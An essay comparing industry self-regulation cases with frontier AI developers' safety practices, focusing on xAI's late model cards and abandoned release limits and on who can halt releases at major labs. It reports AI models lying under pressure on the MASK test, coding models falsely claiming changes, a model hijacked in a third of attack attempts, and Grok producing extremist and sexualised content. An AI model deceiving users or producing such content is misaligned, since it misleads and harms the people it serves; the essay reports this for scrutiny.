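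Clearview AI, a small New York company founded in 2017, had made no public promises and had no other products to protect. It copied people's photographs from social media and other websites without asking them, and sold police forces a tool to search the collection. Hill (2021) writes in *Your Face Is Not Your Own* that few people outside law enforcement had heard of Clearview at first, and that its founders worried about how others would react. Her report in The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. Clearview said at the time that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its tool in the previous year. Its collection later grew to 30 billion images, according to the EFF, an American digital rights group.

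The large companies opposed Clearview rather than copying it. Facebook, LinkedIn, Venmo and Google sent letters demanding that it stop taking images from their sites. In November 2021 Facebook shut down the system that recognised its users in photographs, deleting the face data of more than a billion people. When Hill spoke to NPR in October 2023, Google and Meta had still not released a general face search.

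That doesn't prove a convention restrained them. Facebook had just agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data, so it had good legal reasons for caution. Smaller companies behaved differently. PimEyes, a website that began in Poland, lets anyone search for a face. In 2025 the press reported that Meta was considering face recognition for its smart glasses, so its restraint may turn out to be only a delay.

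Courts and regulators dealt with Clearview piecemeal. In 2022 Clearview settled a case in Illinois by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States, but it could still sell to police in other states. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million that year, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview denied that European data protection law applied to it. Britain's regulator spent more than three years in litigation over whether it had authority over an American company that sold only to foreign police forces.

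Clearview's breach led to a binding rule in the European Union, whose AI Act has since February 2025 prohibited AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. The United States has no equivalent rule, and police there regularly use Clearview's tool. Hill said in 2023 that nothing in federal law addressed what the company had done.

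### Gene-edited babies

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on to its own children. The organisers of a 2015 international summit said that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. Chinese government guidance from 2003 also banned this, but carried no serious penalties.

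In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to disable a gene that helps HIV enter immune cells. Other scientists objected that the technology was not ready and that the edit risked harm for little benefit, since the girls were not at high risk of infection (Scientific American, *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*). He defended his work by citing a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which had said that trials might be permissible one day under strict conditions.

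He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. On 30 December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. By then there were three edited children, according to Yicai Global's *He Jiankui Gets 3 years for Illegal Human Embryo Gene-Editing* (2019). KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* reports that the court found he had hoped to profit from the technology, forged documents and deceived patients and doctors.

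He Jiankui was convicted of "illegal medical practice", according to Scientific American's *CRISPR Babies Scientist Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison*. China had no specific crime of gene-editing a baby, so prosecutors used a general one. Julian Hitchcock, a lawyer who specialises in the field, told Chemistry World that it had been unclear which law, if any, He had broken. Hitchcock thought the verdict gave the court wide discretion and would not inspire confidence.

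China then made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, effective March 2021, with up to seven years in prison in serious cases. In 2024 the government issued ethical guidelines that ruled out clinical germline editing for the time being. An international commission concluded in 2020 that the technique was not yet safe enough for use, and the World Health Organization published recommendations on governing it in 2021, but neither could bind any country.

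By the end of 2025, nobody other than He Jiankui had publicly announced the birth of a gene-edited child. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature and he did not go ahead. The gene-editing researcher Kiran Musunuru expected He's prison sentence to deter others, "certainly in China and possibly elsewhere". It is hard to tell how much deterrence was needed, because most scientists had condemned the experiment before He was sentenced. Commercial interest has since returned, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

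### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

All four rules were unwritten, or nearly so, but the chemical industry tried writing its rules down. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join.

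*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme that made many demands but did little to check compliance. Its ten principles and six codes included over 100 management practices, but the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without stating how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

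King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a government record of emissions from American factories, for 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in a given year. For plant i in year t, its relative emissions were

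REᵢₜ = Eᵢₜ − E*ᵢₜ,

where E is the plant's weighted emissions and E* is the estimate. A positive number meant that the plant was dirtier than similar plants. King and Lenox averaged the plants of each company, giving more weight to larger ones, and compared how the scores of members and non-members changed from year to year.

Members tended to be large, well known and dirtier than their peers, and they improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it can easily miss an effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped.

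The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period. Most of the acceleration after 1990 came from non-members, while members improved no faster than before. This may be because the programme drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it, as King and Lenox suggest. Members may have been using the programme to shield themselves from scrutiny.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised King and Lenox's earlier study on two grounds. Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect pollution, and the figures King and Lenox used to estimate changes in output were unreliable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger examined 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. To account for companies choosing whether to join, they used facts about each company's other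 plants. For example, if strict local rules force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company, but those rules don't make its Louisiana plant any cleaner.

Even with their better method, they found that members' plants did not, on average, reduce pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the test, toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7% to 9% higher at members' plants, which would cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. Both studies cover the programme before 2002, when it had no independent certification. But they show that companies can sign a detailed code, report every year and behave much as they would have otherwise.

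### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One careless operator could ruin the reputation of every nuclear company, the same problem chemical companies would have after Bhopal. That December nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that every organisation that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously since then. There were 27 members in 2007.

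The system centres on peer review. About every two years, a team of some 20 people, many of them on loan from other companies, spends two weeks at a plant watching how its staff work. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a private yearly meeting, the chief executives hear each other's grades, and those with poor results have to explain them. The visitors know how a plant should run, so they are harder to fool than an outsider filling in a form, and they take what they learn back to their own plants.

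Nuclear companies insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which can read INPO's evaluations and charges less for well-rated plants. INPO can also suspend a member. It had never done so by 2007, but it warned that a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance and so might struggle to keep operating. Responsible Care had no comparable threat, since a chemical company could leave the association and keep making chemicals.

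The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs both with its power to close a plant. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed that backing. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO kept writing to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but the problems continued for more than two years. Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) records that the NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. Once the plant was earning nothing, peer pressure worked quickly. A panel that INPO had convened condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

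INPO's own figures show a large improvement in the industry's record. A typical plant in the early 1980s ran at 63% of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran at more than 91%, most had no such shutdowns, and radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because there is no group of non-members to compare with, regulation also became stricter after 1979, and companies earn more when their plants run without interruption. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. In 2002 inspectors found that acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, even though INPO had been evaluating plants for two decades.

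Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, considered it highly successful, and King and Lenox draw on his account to explain why it did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". James Ellis, who used to run INPO, asked "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" in the title of his talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). He recalled the 97 cancelled plants and billions of dollars in lost capital that had frightened the industry into cooperating.

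Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, but they compete for customers at least as hard as chemical companies do. In 1985, a nuclear company could lend its best engineers to a neighbouring utility without helping a rival take its business.

### Collapse and recovery

| Case | What other companies or scientists did | What the breaker or a poor performer faced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
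| Hostile takeovers, 1974 | Most leading banks joined in over the following years; Goldman Sachs long refused to advise hostile bidders | Little beyond disapproval | The convention collapsed, and laws regulated the bids |
| Spirits advertising, 1996 | The distillers' association dropped its ban within five months; the four big networks refused the advertisements | Refusal by the networks, and threats of a law when NBC gave way | The distillers' rule collapsed; the networks' rule lasted for years and then loosened |
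| Face search, exposed in 2020 | Google and Meta had not released a general tool by late 2023; some smaller companies offered one | Lawsuits, fines and limits on sales | Large companies held back; EU law replaced part of the convention |
| Germline editing, 2018 | Nobody had announced another birth by the end of 2025 | Dismissal, prison and a fine | The rule recovered, with a criminal law behind it in China |
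| Responsible Care, from 1989 | Members improved no faster than non-members | Gentle pressure, with no outside checks before 2002 | The code lasted, with no measurable benefit |
| INPO, from 1979 | Every operator stayed a member | Peer review, higher premiums and possible closure by the NRC | Safety improved greatly, though INPO's share of the credit is uncertain |

The rules that held up best had someone outside the competition who could punish violators. Chinese prosecutors could imprison He Jiankui without editing any embryos themselves, and the networks could refuse Seagram's commercials. This fits the condition from game theory that others must be able to punish a breach without giving up the practice. Morgan Stanley's rivals could only criticise it or compete with it, and competing was lucrative.

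What others stood to gain by following also mattered. Distillers with falling sales wanted what Seagram had taken, while Google had an enormous business to protect and little need to sell face search to the police. The breaker's standing mattered too. Morgan Stanley and Seagram led their industries, and their conduct changed what counted as respectable, while Clearview and He were much easier to treat as outsiders. On this evidence, a convention is more likely to fail when a respected member breaks it than when a newcomer does, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of the breaker's standing from that of the profits on offer.

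Gatekeepers can help uphold a convention only if the firm breaking it needs their consent. Seagram needed a network's consent to reach that network's audience, though it could advertise on cable instead. An AI company that sells access to its models through its own website, or publishes the weights for anyone to copy, may not need permission from a rival or anyone else.

None of this shows how often conventions fail. Like the constitutional examples, these cases are famous because something dramatic happened. A bank that considered a hostile bid in 1965 and decided against it would not have become a famous case. King and Lenox warn that even their study of some 1,500 companies is a single case, because it covers one industry with one programme. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to list conventions before knowing which would survive, and nobody seems to have done that.

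## What happened when new AI developers skipped the practices?

Some new AI companies have also skipped an established practice. The best documented case is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Unlike Clearview, xAI had made a public promise. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, agreeing among other things to be open about its models' capabilities, unsuitable uses and risks. In February 2025 it published a draft framework for managing the risks of future models (xAI, 2025) and planned to update it within three months. The update was about seven weeks overdue when xAI released its next flagship model in July.

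### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. It had not published safety tests for earlier Grok models either, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. That same week an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had to apologise.

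Safety researchers at two rival companies then criticised xAI in public. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to comment on a competitor, but called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless". Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least tested their models before release and recorded the results (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*).

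Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, and xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed.

On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published its finished framework and its first model card, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The card rated the overall risk as low but named Grok 4's knowledge of biology as the greatest concern. On a test of practical virology, the web version of Grok 4 scored 71%, compared with about 22% for human experts. xAI had added filters to block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons, but it did not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filters were working in July.

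The criticism may have prompted xAI to publish, but there are other possible reasons. xAI had promised the framework in February, before anyone complained about Grok 4. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models also took effect on 2 August, and xAI noted in the card that the versions it had tested were available in the EU. xAI has not explained the timing.

### What a missing report shows

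Barak thought it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training, while Marks wrote that xAI had not assessed safety before release. Al-Sibai concluded that nobody outside the company could know. The August model card did not show whether xAI had tested Grok 4 before release, because xAI reported results for the versions then available and gave no dates for the tests. Even if Hendrycks was right that xAI tested Grok 4 before release, xAI could have run most of the published tests afterwards.

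A missing report is stronger evidence that a developer skipped testing when most developers who test also publish. Suppose 80 of 100 developers test their models and 72 of those publish a report, while the 20 who don't test have nothing to publish. Of the 28 developers without a report, 8 have tested, so a missing report lowers the chance that a developer tested from 80% to 29%. If only 16 of the 80 published, 64 of the 84 developers without a report would have tested, and a missing report would lower the chance only to 76%.

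These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a less obvious harm of breaking the convention. While nearly every developer publishes, a company's failure to publish is a warning sign. If enough developers stopped publishing, outsiders would learn little from any one company's silence, even if every developer were still testing.

A published report is not proof of good testing either. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI admitted that its earlier cards had described tests of refusing harmful requests as covering several languages when, because of an error, the results were for English only. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, relies mostly on public documents. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and that it finds poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice.

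### A limit that lasted eight days

In its framework of 20 August, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and its "dishonesty rate" on MASK had to be less than 1 in 2. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one question, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living mammoths. The testers also ask the model neutrally what it believes, and they count a lie if its beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them.

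On 28 August xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), its dishonesty rate was 71.9%, over the limit of 50%. xAI did not mention the limit in the card. It considered the model safe because the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking, and because xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. xAI thought the high rate might be partly due to its safety training, which had taught the model to answer any request that did not show a clear intent to do something prohibited.

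Neither reason was part of the limit, which applied to any model xAI deployed. The second is also weak because xAI wrote in the same card that people could use the model for general chat. Honesty matters in coding too, and by 2026 xAI was testing whether its coding models falsely claimed to have made changes.

xAI did have a possible defence in its own framework. It had written that for some kinds of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identified. Its example was giving trusted defenders a model with dangerous hacking skills, which is very different from offering a coding model to the public. In any case, xAI did not invoke this exception in the card.

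xAI chose both the MASK test and the limit, then ignored the limit the first time a new model failed the test. That does not show that Grok Code Fast 1 was dangerous. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own. If so, a model that met the limit would have been hardly any safer in that respect.

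### The record up to December 2026

xAI continued to publish cards, though not always on time. The dates and MASK results for seven of its models are as follows:

| Model | First available | Date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
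| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 27% on a modified test |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% with new grading |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | Corrected five days later |

Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the MASK limit when it answered without reasoning first, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. xAI again concluded in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that the risk was low. Grok 4.1 came in just under the MASK limit. Whether it met the biology limit depended on whether xAI counted attempts to trick the filter, which its framework had not specified. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions asked directly, but 20% of those that came with such an attempt. The model itself might still have refused some of the questions the filter missed.

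At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with California's new law and kept both limits. Two months later it opened a beta version of Grok 4.20 to users (*Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*). The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated seven weeks after that and was more informative than the first card. xAI had given outside evaluators an early version of the model to look for deception and test its refusals. It also disclosed that attackers hijacked the model in 33% of attempts on a standard test, compared with 2% in the card for Grok 4.

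By then Musk's rocket company SpaceX owned xAI, which it had bought in February 2026. SpaceX listed its shares in June and renamed the AI business SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

xAI (2026) removed both numerical limits in a framework dated 30 June 2026. The framework requires a safety evaluation before a model's public release, using terms from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it leaves the final decision to an overall judgment of the evidence. The company launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and dated the model card 14 July, six days later. California's law already required a report by the time of deployment, but the card's date does not prove a breach, because xAI could have published the required information elsewhere.

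SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) called its MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The company had also stopped counting an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. That correction is reasonable, given questions like the one about mammoths, but it means the fall from 27% to 0.67% is not evidence that the model had become more honest.

These changes resemble what Chafetz and Pozen call decomposition. SpaceXAI still tests for honesty and publishes the results, but it no longer commits to a number. In August 2025, anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and see a breach. Under the new framework, outsiders would have to dispute the company's judgment, which is much harder.

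In August, SpaceX published the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated the day of the model's release. Five days later it corrected several results in the card, including those on hacking, self-harm and MASK. In September it launched Grok 4.7 with changes that Deutscher (2026) called safety upgrades in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

xAI never signed the White House commitments of 2023, but its new owner has joined their successor. SpaceX is one of six companies that agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Reuters reported on 3 December. It is too early to know whether this will change how the company tests Grok.

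### Did xAI lose customers or contracts?

There is little sign that xAI lost business because of the missing card or the broken limit. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and several other coding tools offered Grok Code Fast 1 free at launch, according to a post by xAI that gihyo.jp (2025) reproduced. Microsoft also offers the model through its cloud service. Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1* directs customers to xAI's card and requires them to use Microsoft's own content-safety service, so Microsoft could add protection without refusing to sell the model. Google, whose own models compete with Grok, sells access to versions up to Grok 4.7, according to Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models*.

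US government agencies also kept buying from xAI. The Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million on 14 July 2025, five days after the release of Grok 4. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, reportedly dropped a planned deal with xAI that summer because of the Hitler episode, but signed one in September. Investors put $20 billion into xAI in January 2026, and SpaceX's share listing in June was the largest on record.

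xAI did have trouble attracting business customers. They generally preferred models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *As Grok flounders, SpaceX bets future on beating Big Tech at AI* (2026). A commentator could infer that buyers distrusted xAI's approach to safety, but they may simply have found the other models better.

Visible harm brought stronger reactions than missing paperwork. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok because users were making sexualised images of real people with it, and xAI restricted its image tools. In December New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children and that the defendants had ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). A former engineer, Devin Kim, had sued xAI and SpaceX in June, claiming that xAI dismissed him for raising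 safety concerns, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). These are allegations, but they suggest that a developer with poor safety practices may face consequences only after somebody is hurt, and from courts and regulators rather than customers.

### DeepSeek, Z.ai and the Chinese system

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released the weights of its reasoning model R1. It also published a detailed technical report, which may be why Barak included DeepSeek among the developers that customarily publish system cards. But the report mainly covered how DeepSeek had trained the model and contained little about dangerous capabilities.

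DeepSeek disclosed more about R1's safety after peer review, an unusual form of scrutiny for an AI model. It submitted a paper on R1 to the journal *Nature*, whose referees asked for more information about safety. The version published in September 2025 included safety tests, in which DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate and similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The referees changed what DeepSeek disclosed, but the new information came eight months after anyone could download the model.

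R1 spread despite the safety tests missing from its original report. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart within days of R1's release. Italy soon blocked the app and Australia banned it from government devices, but their reasons were data protection and security, respectively, not the missing safety tests.

DeepSeek and two other leading Chinese open-weight developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, still had no published safety frameworks when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. Z.ai is the more surprising case because, unlike DeepSeek, it had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 (as Zhipu AI), which included a promise to publish one.

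The institute's reviewers considered Z.ai more transparent than other Chinese developers and credited it with building some safety research into its products. Z.ai was also the only Chinese company to answer their survey. The reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave.

Z.ai has moved somewhat towards the established practices by briefly staging access to GLM-5.3. It may have been responding to outside tests of GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3's greater hacking ability was reason enough for more caution.

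The United States restricted exports to Z.ai in January 2025 because the company had allegedly helped the Chinese military, which Z.ai denies, and not because of any missing report.

Chinese developers answer to the government more than to a shared habit of publication, which may explain some of these gaps. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion. Under an official technical standard, they are expected to check that their models refuse at least 95% of a set of prohibited questions. The results go to the authorities, so they can do a lot of testing that foreigners never see. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies also signed safety commitments drawn up by a domestic industry alliance.

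The Future of Life Institute explained the Chinese system to its reviewers so that they would not judge every company by Western habits of voluntary disclosure. The reviewers accepted that regulation explained much of the Chinese companies' behavior but did not think it was enough. They called full deference to the government on the most extreme risks "complete passivity".

Their objection is strongest for open-weight models. The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and much of the testing concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. A foreign user who downloads the weights can run them outside that system. The Chinese government may also know things about a model that would help people in other countries, but those people have no right to see the test results.

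### Mistral's defence of openness

Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, also signed the Seoul commitments. But it was not among the twelve developers that METR listed in December 2025 as having published frameworks. It came last in the institute's index, whose reviewers thought its leaders played down the risks of frontier AI. Like DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, it did not answer the survey.

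Mistral replied that the index penalises open models. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company argued that businesses using open weights can add the controls they need. It also warned of a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" and said that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that power.

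Part of this argument is right. Outsiders need the developer's goodwill to test a closed model but not an open-weight one. The index also clearly favours closed models on one measure, whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by retraining a model.

But openness does not explain why a company would publish no safety framework. Most of the index's 37 measures, such as those on whistleblowing and testing before release, apply equally to open and closed models. Outsiders can examine open weights only after release, which is too late to affect it. And the controls a business adds to its own copy do not restrain someone who downloads another copy to cause harm.

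Mistral may have a safety framework that it has not published. In 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the riskiest models give their safety framework to the European Commission and may publish just a summary. The lack of a public framework did not deter investors. In September 2025, seven months after the deadline for publishing the frameworks promised at Seoul, the chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral. There is no public sign that criticism has since changed Mistral's approach.

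### Did other developers copy them?

Before xAI released Grok 4, Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one. xAI had already released models without cards by then, but neither company cited xAI's example. In August 2025, a month after Grok 4 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5 and published its system card the same day. If xAI's breach had made such reports seem unnecessary, OpenAI would have had an early opportunity to skip one with GPT-5.

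DeepSeek's example was more influential, though what others copied was its openness. Days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but it kept up its own testing and reporting. It had delayed the models in July for more safety tests, and it published a model card with them. To estimate the worst that users might do, it also trained and tested a version made as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

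The lack of safety frameworks at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral did not lead other companies to withdraw theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks before the Future of Life Institute released its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The institute linked the timing to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so the frameworks' survival is weak evidence that the convention of publishing them would have held without the law.

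## What can stop a company's own leaders from setting the practices aside?

A published safety framework restrains a company only if someone inside can make its leaders follow it. The people who test a model may advise against releasing it, but they work for the executives who want to sell it. Frontier developers therefore depend on their leaders' self-restraint unless a board, a committee or the staff can stop those leaders. Blick and Hennessy thought Britain depended on its leaders' self-restraint in the same way.

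### Who decides on a release

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employees assess a new model's dangers and senior managers decide whether to accept them. The companies differ more in who can overrule those managers and who can rewrite the policy. The table below compares the arrangements in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in force since 8 July 2026) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). Google (2026) also reports in an update on its responsible AI work that a "Launch Review forum" approves DeepMind's model releases.

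| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety staff test the model, and a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results | Internal experts test the models and draft a risk report, which colleagues criticise | Staff test the model, with other experts as needed |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Launch Review forum approves releases, and an "appropriate governance function" accepts the risk |
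| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, which usually hears afterwards | The framework names nobody |
| Who changes the policy | The leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes |

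OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The company's leaders appoint its members and its chair, give the members one-year terms, and may decide without it. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended removing the leaders' power to override the group. One argument against this is that a single executive with the final say can act quickly in an emergency and can't blame a committee for a bad decision. A veto would also achieve little while the leaders choose the members, because they could replace a stubborn member within a year.

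OpenAI's board has a stronger check in its Safety and Security Committee. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that a nonprofit controls. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the change, says the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions in return. One lets the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, require safeguards and halt a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Its requests for more information had also held up other models, and Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

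The campaigners doubt the committee can do much more than this. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the others would have to check decisions made by a business they also help to run.

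At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decides with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. In 2024 Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders. After they decide, the two tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors.

The board and the Trust must both approve in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. A leader who wants to use a norm-breaker to justify going ahead therefore needs their consent. This check is weaker because the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people seeking approval, also interprets the policy and so has a large say in whether approval is needed.

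Leaders who find a policy inconvenient can also try to change it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, each with the board's approval and a public list of changes. The Trust cannot veto these changes, although the April version gave it the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. OpenAI's leaders can revise the *Preparedness Framework* themselves. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law. The company presents material changes in that document to the board's committee "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for approval.

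Google DeepMind has published the least about who decides. Its framework has one paragraph on governance, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "thin". Google also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, but says the council complements the launch reviews rather than approving models. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It asked Google DeepMind to settle who has that authority, appoint an executive risk officer and submit to independent audits.

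### The dismissal of Sam Altman

This kind of formal authority has had one serious test. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled the business. They owed no duty to investors and had full legal power to choose the chief executive. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

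The board had the power to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The staff also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On 21 November the company announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only member kept from the old one.

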